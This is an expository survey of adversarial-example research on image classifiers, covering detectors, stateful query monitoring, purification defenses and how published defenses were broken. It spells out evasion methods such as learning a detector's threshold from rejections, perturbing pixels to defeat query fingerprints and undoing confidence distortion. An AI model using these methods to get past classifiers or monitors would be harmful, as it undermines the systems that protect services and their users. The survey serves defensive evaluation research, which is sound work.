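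The guarantee depends on how fast the model's output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves the output scores by at most L·d. The gap between two scores can then change by at most √2·L·d. Suppose the right class leads by q(x) on the original image, and a wrong class leads by q(x′) on the altered one. The attack has to eliminate the first lead and build the second, so

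q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε

The detector never sees the original image, but q(x) cannot be negative if the model classified that image correctly. Every successful adversarial example within the budget therefore has a lead of at most √2·L·ε, and the detector can reject any input with a lead that small. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. An attacker within the budget cannot get past this confidence threshold, because the network's structure limits how large a false lead can become.

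The proof requires a known, small L, which only specially built networks have. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each input. Their simpler version runs a short attack on the incoming image z, with up to ten steps inside the budget, and reaches a point z′. If q(z′) is the lead that the original answer still has there, negative if it has fallen behind, then

estimated L = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

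and the detector rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · (estimated L) · ε. Substituting the first formula into the second reduces the test to q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector rejects an image if its own attack changes the model's answer.

This test makes sense even without a Lipschitz constant, because every adversarial example within the budget is near a point that the model classifies differently, namely the original image. A perfect search would always find such a point, but ten steps may not. The detector also rejects every legitimate image whose label a short attack can change, and on an ordinary network that can be most of them. The table shows the share of legitimate images rejected at different ℓ2 budgets. The first row uses a known L, and the others use the simpler estimate.

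| Network | Dataset | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | Attacks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, built so that L = 1 | CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% | 100% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 29.5% | 74.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 18.0% | 29.8% | 95–98% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 9.0% | 24.6% | 34.4% | over 99% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 2.8% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 97–98% |

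At 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, the detector rejects nearly everything unless adversarial training has already made the network robust. The ImageNet figures look better partly because the budgets are tiny for images of that size. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each color value by about a third of a brightness level. A variant for ℓ∞ attacks rejected 90.5% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

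On ordinary networks, the guarantee is also weaker than "certified" suggests, because it covers an adversarial example only if the estimated L is large enough. That was true of 62% to 82% of the successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Checking whether L is large enough requires the original image, so an operator cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a particular input. Speed is also a limit, since the simpler version took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor, while Zhang and colleagues say a self-driving car has tens of milliseconds.

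### The base-rate problem

Even a detector with excellent test results can be wrong about most of the inputs it rejects, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are attacks, of which the detector rejects 90 and misses 10.
- 99,900 are legitimate, of which it rejects 999.

It rejects 1,089 inputs in total, and only 90 of them, or about 8%, are attacks. In general, if r is the share of attacks among all inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

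share of rejected inputs that are attacks = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

With the published rates and the same 1 attack in 1,000, this gives:

| Detector | Detection | False alarms | Attacks among rejected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.93% | 1.7% |
| Feature squeezing with a stricter limit on false alarms | 61.9% | 1.28% | 4.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, simpler version, ViT-B/16, ε = 0.1 | 97.4% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
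| Hypothetical detector | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |

The false-alarm rate matters most. In the original example, raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase the share of flagged inputs that are attacks only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. But the two rows for feature squeezing show how much detection can fall when the false-alarm rate is lowered. Small experiments also cannot measure false-alarm rates as low as 0.1%. Xu and colleagues tested for false alarms on about 550 legitimate CIFAR-10 images, where that rate would usually produce one false alarm or none.

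Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000. That year, Stefan Axelsson argued that systems for detecting intruders on computer networks need very low false-alarm rates to be useful, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for detecting malicious commands that, in practice, produced far more false positives than the team had expected, enough to flood the analysts. The team still preferred extra alerts to missed attacks.

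A detector can be worthwhile even if most of its rejections are false alarms. In the example, it reduces the share of attacks among the inputs that get through from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. Some false alarms are also useful, because detectors tend to reject inputs that are unusual or close to a boundary between classes, where the model is more likely to be wrong. Whether the reduction in attacks justifies 999 false alarms depends on how much harm a rejection does.

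### What happens to rejected inputs

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different fallback for each use: human review for content moderation, a second form of identification for a face-recognition gate, and a safe stop for a self-driving car. Some of these are far more burdensome than others. Asking for a password after a failed face scan takes one person a few seconds, though the delays would probably fall mostly on people who look unlike the training images.

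Human review is expensive at scale. At the rates in the example, a platform that receives a million images a day would have to review 10,890 of them. At 30 seconds each, that is about 91 hours of work a day to find 900 attacks. Images are at least easy to review. A small perturbation doesn't change what a person sees, so reviewers can supply the right answer without working out whether anyone tampered with the picture. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors can also show them the training images that most resemble the input. Malware is harder to review because its author is trying to deceive people as well as the classifier.

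Stopping a car is the most disruptive fallback. A camera system that classifies ten frames a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The car could wait for several rejections in a row before stopping, but consecutive frames look alike, so false alarms would tend to come in runs too. Attackers can also exploit rejection itself. Someone who only wants to stop traffic, or to overload a team of reviewers, can send inputs that the detector rejects, without having to fool the classifier.

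An online service can also use rejections to find attackers. Xu and colleagues note that an attacker often has to try many inputs before one works, and that a detector may flag the failures. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged 22% of failed attempts. If each attempt were independent, ten failures would trigger at least one alarm 92% of the time. But ten legitimate images would do so 40% of the time, so the service would have to look for repeated alarms before blocking anyone. Attackers who develop their examples on a copy of the model, or on a substitute, never send their failed attempts to the service.

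## Why detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

Attackers who know about a detector have usually evaded it, even though rejecting an altered image seems easier than classifying it correctly. A theorem explains why a strong detector should be about as hard to build as a strong classifier.

### Ten detectors tested

For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner collected ten detectors from seven recent papers. Three use a second network to recognize altered images. Three use principal component analysis, which rewrites data as a sum of patterns ranked by how much of the variation each explains. Two compare the statistics of suspicious and natural images. The other two classify the image again, one after blurring it and one after switching off random parts of the network.

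The study considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, a perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to it, and a limited-knowledge attacker knows its design and training method but has to craft examples against a copy and transfer them.

The table shows how well the detectors worked against attackers with zero and perfect knowledge. "Larger" compares the average ℓ2 size of the changes with the size needed when there is no detector.

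| Detector | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on digits | Evaded; changes 10% larger |
| Second network, looking at the image | Caught 98% on digits | Evaded; changes 13% larger |
| Second network, looking at inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded; changes 34% larger |
| Minor principal components of the image | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
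| Classifier limited to major principal components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms | – |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 images | – |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on digits; changes 86% larger |
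| Randomly switching off parts of the network | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time; changes 80% larger on digits, about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence examples | Evaded; changes no larger |

To evade a second network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. Suppose the detector gives an image a score D, which is positive if it judges the image to be altered. The merged network has one more class, "adversarial", with the score

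(D + 1) × (highest score of any ordinary class)

If "cat" leads with a score of 10 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If the attacker changes the image until D is −0.2, the extra class scores only 8, and the system answers "cat". The attacker can run a standard attack on the merged network, because any image that the network classifies as the target class has also passed the detector.

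This method did not work at first against the detector that switches off random parts of the network. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. It measures how much the predicted probabilities vary between runs, and that quantity was badly scaled for gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner then attacked several random versions of the network at once, so that all gave the same wrong answer, and succeeded 98% of the time. Stopping after the first attempt would have made the detector look fairly good.

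Some detectors relied on a quirk of the handwritten digits, whose border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Ordinary attacks make these pixels slightly positive, which shows up in the minor principal components. But an attacker can leave the border alone, and CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border. The detector based on the last hidden layer failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples looked more like the training images than the originals did.

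Attackers often needed only limited knowledge of the detector. Against the extra "adversarial" class, examples made on a copy succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to transfer to an undefended network. A few detectors did make attacks harder on digits, where the largest changes were starting to become visible, but on CIFAR-10 the changes remained invisible for every detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded that randomness was the most promising approach. They recommended that designers test against attackers who know the detector and report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

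### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason to doubt detectors than the failure of ten earlier ones, which does not show that an eleventh will fail. He counts a detector as robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as an error, so a detector cannot score well by rejecting everything.

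The theorem states that anyone who has a detector that is robust at distance ε on, say, 75% of images can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least 75% of images. The classifier handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, give its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and give the label of that image.
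3. If there is no such image, guess.

The proof takes an image x on which the detector is robust at ε, and an attacker who moves it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that can be:

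d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′, and it never accepts an image within ε of x with a wrong label, so the label is right.

For example, if the detector's guarantee holds for changes of up to 8 brightness levels, an attacker on the classifier may change each value by up to 4. If a value goes from 120 to 124, the search includes values from 120 to 128. All of these are within 8 levels of the original, so the detector's guarantee covers them.

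Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one bit of 000, the nearest valid word is still 000, and the receiver recovers the message. If noise flips two bits, the receiver gets a word such as 011. The receiver can tell that an error occurred because 011 isn't valid, but the nearest valid word is 111, which is wrong. The code can detect two errors but correct only one. In the theorem, accepted images correspond to valid words, and the search corresponds to finding the nearest one.

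### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on the incoming image and searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's answer.

Suppose the classifier is robust on x at ε/2. The search around x finds no other label, so the detector accepts x. Now suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε away. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier labels x̂ incorrectly, the search around x̂ finds a different label, and the detector rejects x̂. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but this step needs a halfway point, which exists under the usual norms but not under every metric.

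The classifier built from a detector has clean accuracy at least as high as the detector's, but the detector built from a classifier rejects every unaltered image on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The detector of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, which runs a short attack on each incoming image, rejected so many legitimate images for much the same reason.

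Any limit that applies to all classifiers therefore applies to detectors too, at twice the distance. For example, on the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy against perturbations within a distance of 0.2. The same limit holds for a detector at a distance of 0.4.

### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he calculated the robust accuracy implied by its error rates and compared it with that of the best robust classifier at half the budget. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of unaltered images, raised false alarms on up to 20% and missed up to 19% of attacks. Even if these errors never overlap, its robust accuracy is at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%. The table shows this result, for an ℓ2 budget of 4.0, and six others.

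| Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet (feature squeezing) | ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published figures implied a classifier more robust than any that existed, usually by a wide margin, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. One result on handwritten digits could not have been right, because the attacker was allowed to change an image by more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, which is enough to turn a 3 into an 8.

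Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treated their results as claims about the worst possible attack, which some designers may not have intended. His classifier figures date from about 2021, and classifiers have improved since, so some of the smaller gaps may have closed, but gaps of more than 40 points probably have not.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem does not rule out a fast, robust detector, because the robust classifier it derives from one may be far too slow to use. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 levels, it can take up to nine values, so an exhaustive search would cover about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient search is faster but can miss the images that the detector accepts.

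Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by letting them compute for longer on each image. Lack of data seems to be the main obstacle, since adversarially trained networks are far more robust on their training images than on new ones. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did. A very strong detector would therefore be surprising, but this argument relies on the current state of research and is not a proof. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which robust classification is possible but requires impractical amounts of computing.

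The factor of two also matters. In the audit, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 but only 59% at 10/255, so the option to reject inputs can raise robust accuracy by many percentage points at a given perturbation budget. Certified defenses show a similar pattern. One detector had a proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and one classifier had 39% at 4/255.

Finally, the proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so the theorem does not cover attacks that put a sticker on an object. Such an attack changes one patch of the image by any amount, and the usual measure is the size of the patch. This measure violates the triangle inequality because changing two patches in opposite corners is not equivalent to changing one patch of their combined size.

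### Watching a user's queries

Tramèr's classifier runs the detector on images that nobody has sent, so the detector's decision must depend on the image alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that instead looks for the long series of similar queries a black-box attacker sends while searching for an adversarial example. A photograph that would pass on its own can fail if it arrives after 50 near-copies. Such a detector can work without information about the right label, so the theorem does not apply to it.

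The detector stores each user's recent queries as lists of 256 numbers, produced by a network trained to give similar images similar lists. For each new query, it computes the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger it if they arrived in random order.

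Two standard attacks that used only the model's labels still succeeded every time, but they triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average, and an attacker would need a new account after each detection. Chen and colleagues tried to disguise the queries by changing their brightness, rotating them or passing them through a network trained to make them look different to the detector. With the best disguise, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. If the service stored each user's last 10,000 queries, an attacker could avoid detection by sending 10,000 unrelated images before each query that would trigger it. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with about $20 without the detector.

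A detector of this kind cannot detect adversarial examples made on another model. Chen and colleagues suggested combining it with adversarial training on examples made for other models. This cut the success rate of transferred FGSM examples from 73.8% to 14.4% but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The detector also fails if the attacker obtains the model's weights or will accept any misclassification, since a classifier that is 92% accurate gets about one in 13 ordinary images wrong.

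### Attackers who learn from rejections

The protection also works only if attackers can't easily get new accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) criticized the design of Chen and colleagues for catching only a small share of an attack's queries, which lets a persistent attacker continue from other accounts. Blacklight checks each query against a single store of earlier queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints of many segments of the image, and rejects the query if too many of its fingerprints match those of an earlier one. Standard attacks against it failed completely.

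Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, pointed out that each rejection tells the attacker something about the threshold. Their attack works in three steps:

1. Send copies of an image with a certain amount of random noise, and count the rejections.
2. Adjust the amount by binary search until it is the smallest that the service rarely rejects.
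3. Estimate the gradient with noise of that size, replacing any rejected query with a new random one.

The attacker sets the size of each move through the image space in the same way. Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks. On CIFAR-10, the original attacks never succeeded against Blacklight, while the adapted ones succeeded 81% to 99% of the time. Against each of the four defenses they tested, including the one from Chen and colleagues, at least one attack succeeded 99% or more of the time. Attackers could beat Chen and colleagues' defense without the new method, because faster attacks had appeared since 2019, one of which needed only two accounts on average.

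The extra queries cost at most about $18. One attack took about 1,500 queries against Blacklight instead of 900, which would add less than a dollar at typical prices. Making Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) formalized this trade-off between detection and false alarms in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, deriving upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these defenses.

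### Newer defenses against query attacks

Later detectors examine the whole series of queries instead of the closest match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack's queries form a tree, with a cluster around one point, then a step to a new point and another cluster, while ordinary queries form no regular pattern. Feng and colleagues' attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight.

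Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found a simpler way to evade Blacklight. Changing one pixel in each segment by about one rounding step changes the fingerprints but hardly changes the image, so an attacker can hide the similarity between queries without first learning the threshold.

Their own detector keeps its rounding random and secret, and also tests whether the model's confidence drifts over a series of similar queries. Confidence tends to drift during an attack because attackers choose each query based on earlier answers. Stills from a security camera also look alike, but the model's confidence in them shows no such trend. In a stream of ImageNet photographs, camera stills and attacks, the new detector caught nearly all attack queries with a false-positive rate of 6%. Blacklight caught 91% with a false-positive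 rate of 42%, mostly because it flagged camera stills.

Lee and colleagues report that their detector also withstands Feng and colleagues' method, but that method targets the similarity test. An attacker might weaken the second test by sending each batch of queries in random order. The detector also waits for 15 similar queries before running the second test, which is too late to stop the fastest attacks. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, one attack that randomly rotated and shifted its queries got past Blacklight on 33% of CIFAR-10 images, using two queries on average.

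Other defenses give attackers misleading confidence scores. Attacks that use these scores usually keep a change if it narrows the gap between the right class and the runner-up. A 2022 defense called Adversarial Attack on Attackers distorts the reported gap so that it sometimes grows when the true gap shrinks. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) got around this by reversing the search direction whenever progress stopped. On one ImageNet network, this cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

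Their replacement divides the possible gaps into intervals of length τ, and each interval into thin strips. The reported gap moves with the true gap in one strip and against it in the next, so neither direction is reliable for long. Fu and colleagues tried four search tactics on three ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. Under the most damaging tactic, the defended networks had accuracies of 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4%, compared with 1.6%, 3.1% and 15.1% for the undefended networks.

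None of the four tactics tried to undo the distortion, although the published formula makes this possible. With the default settings (τ = 6), a true gap of 9 falls in the interval that starts at 6, and the service reports it as either 9.9 or 6.9, depending on the strip. A reported value comes from a reversed strip exactly when it lies in the lowest 30% of its interval, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which rule applied and recover the 9 in both cases. The defense therefore depends on keeping its settings secret. It also leaves every predicted label unchanged, so it has no effect on attackers who use only labels or who transfer examples from another model.

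## Defenses broken since 2020 and how claims are now tested

By 2020, most designers tried to break their own defenses before publishing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defenses with adaptive tests had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses and found every one weaker than its designers had reported.

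### Thirteen published defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences to cover a wide range of ideas, so the sample is not random. They reported on every defense they chose, and the designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked. The table shows six of the defenses on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255 for all except Ensemble Diversity, which has a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

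| Defense | Method | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer; adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each learn a different two-way split of the classes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Combines networks trained to make varied predictions | 48.4% | 0% |
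| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image; adversarially trained | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the input with other images and averages the answers | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

Three of these defenses, k-Winners Take All, ME-Net and the per-class detectors, were less robust than ordinary adversarial training alone. Mixup Inference added almost nothing to the 42.5% robust accuracy of the model it ran on.

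One of the thirteen defenses protected speech recognition. It transcribed the first half of a recording separately and rejected the recording if the result differed from the first half of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues made recordings that produced a chosen transcript and passed this check every time. The median change to a recording was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

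### Why the designers' tests fell short

Some attacks stopped too early. Ensemble Diversity tested its defense with 10 steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range can therefore move only halfway across, back to its original value. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps cut it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three random starts per image to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack cut it to zero.

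Other attacks used the wrong objective. In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, the system answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If a photo of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the attack raises both by 4, "dog" rises to 6 but "cat" rises to 9, so the answer is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized a wrong class's lead over all the other classes, and repeated this for each wrong class. This cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

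Randomness also caused problems in testing. The Mixup Inference paper ran several attacks on each image and averaged the resulting perturbations, but an average of failed attacks usually fails as well. Averaging the gradient over many random blends at every step of the attack worked much better.

The Odds are Odd detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and checking whether the logits change in an unusual way. This worked on the attacks its designers had tried, because PGD tends to produce examples with abnormally high confidence, and Carlini and Wagner's attack stops so close to the boundary between classes that noise easily changes the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of a real photo from another class, which removed most of the unusual behavior the detector looked for. Detection fell from 71.4% to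 17%, and then to zero when they also averaged over the noise.

Some defenses also had programming errors. One detector's custom version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient, so the tiny gradients of a confident classifier hardly moved the image. The detector used the same code to judge how far an image was from the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 without triggering the detector once.

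Breaking the thirteen defenses required no new techniques, but no single attack worked against all of them. AutoAttack's own evaluation covered four. It only partly succeeded against two of those, although attacks designed for each specific defense broke both completely.

### SABRE: four versions in one spring

SABRE filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. IEEE S&P, one of the main computer security conferences, accepted it for 2024. Diallo and Patras, who designed it, reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

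Some of the published results could not have been right. The paper reported 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any picture plain gray, because pixel values range from 0 to 1 and gray is 0.5. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, gave it screenshots of the paper and a checklist for evaluating defenses.

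The paper also understated the accuracy of adversarial training, which it used for comparison. It reported about 30% on handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3, where the usual figure is around 90%. The designers attributed the difference to training with 7 attack steps instead of 40.

Carlini broke the published code, and the designers responded with three new versions, each of which he also broke.

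| Version | Why the standard attack failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The test code replaced a usable gradient with a crude estimate | Restored the real gradient | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Used a crude estimate for that step | 0% |
| Third | A different rounding step had a gradient of zero | Ignored the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
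| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

Each break took only a line or so of code. The second break was less complete than it appears in the table. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself because the designers had not released one, and on handwritten digits the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. It failed so often because this version rounded every pixel of a digit to fully black or white, as Xu and colleagues had done in 2017. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time against their rounding alone, so SABRE seemed to weaken that defense slightly. With eleven levels instead of two, the attack on digits succeeded every time.

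Carlini did not establish why reversing the steps worked against the fourth version, and the designers did not check the examples he sent them. In response to the original criticisms, they said that SABRE also removes noise from ordinary recordings, which could explain higher accuracy under attack. They added that attacks designed specifically for SABRE were outside their paper's scope, and that their threat model covered only attacks that use gradients. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also choose to ignore it. His point is hard to dispute, because a defense that stops only the attacks in its own paper gives users little protection once the paper is public.

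### Diffusion purification

The best-known recent purifier is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. It adds enough random noise to an image to drown out any perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without retraining the classifier, about the same as that of the best adversarially trained models at the time.

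To attack the whole system, PGD has to compute gradients back through every denoising step, and storing all those steps takes more memory than most graphics processors have. The DiffPure evaluation therefore used an approximate gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed the exact gradient by saving only the intermediate images and recalculating each step as needed. This takes about twice as long, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

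They also tested an energy-based purifier, which adjusts an image in 1,500 small random steps to make it more typical of the training data. The budgets below are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Purifier | Dataset and classifier | Originally reported | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 22% |
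| DiffPure | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 34% |
| Energy-based | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 54.90% | 6.08% |

The new figures come from 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so the ImageNet figures are rough. Du and colleagues trained a smoother version of the network for the energy-based purifier, but this had little effect on the comparison because the older attack left that version at 49.8% accuracy.

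### How many tries the attacker gets

DiffPure adds new random noise on every run, so it can classify the same image correctly once and incorrectly the next time, and its measured robustness depends on how errors are counted. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, seemed to cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues saved DiffAttack's adversarial examples, ran each through DiffPure 50 times and combined the answers, accuracy was 61.57%. They traced such gaps to tests that count an attack as successful as soon as any one run gives a wrong answer. If an image is misclassified on 5% of runs and the attack checks it after each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

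Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that it is often right to count a defense as failing if it fails on any run. A spammer can resend the same image until one copy gets through. If an adversarial image fools the system on 20% of runs, ten attempts succeed at least once 89% of the time. Using this standard and correcting several errors in earlier gradient code, they found that robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Combining 50 runs measures how well a system would do if it purified each image many times before deciding, while the stricter count applies to a system that purifies once and lets the attacker retry.

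The defender can reduce this risk by purifying several copies of the input and taking a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that voting restored some robustness against attacks with a norm budget. They then used smooth changes that affect neighboring pixels together, which are harder for a diffusion model to remove. Accuracy fell to about zero even with voting. This result isn't directly comparable with figures for 8/255, because the attack uses a different kind of budget.

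*TARO* (2026) confirmed that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy under this attack and reported 90.10% for its own purifier. That figure comes from the designers' own test on 64 images, about as much evidence as DiffPure had when it first appeared.

### What the randomness contributes

DiffPure was built on the idea that a diffusion model moves an altered image back toward the original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured the distances and found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images were an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 afterwards. The purifier's noise affected the result about 170 times as much as the differences between the inputs did.

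With the noise held fixed, though, the purifier brought nearby images closer together. It shrank a set of altered images from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24, reducing any difference an attacker had created. Liu and Wei therefore attribute part of the measured robustness to this compression, which they treat as real robustness, and the rest to randomness making good attacks hard to find.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separated these parts by giving the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use. Liu and Wei report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.8% under this attack, compared with 46.84% and 45.83% in two earlier re-evaluations where the attacker didn't know the noise. Real attackers normally wouldn't know it in advance, so 16.8% underestimates the robustness of a system that draws its noise secretly. The figure is a better guide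 to how much protection would remain if someone found a perturbation that worked for most noise.

### Compression that invents detail

Image compression can also act as a purifier, because it discards fine detail and may discard the perturbation with it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several neural networks that compress and reconstruct images. Some are designed to match the original closely, while others fill in plausible new detail, such as realistic leaves on a blurred tree.

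One network of the first kind, Hyperprior, seemed almost invulnerable, since an ImageNet classifier behind it kept 78.72% accuracy under white-box PGD at 8/255. Räber and colleagues then trained a simpler network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient in the attack, and accuracy fell to 0.02%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers did not weaken the original attack, which confirmed that the gradient had been useless to it.

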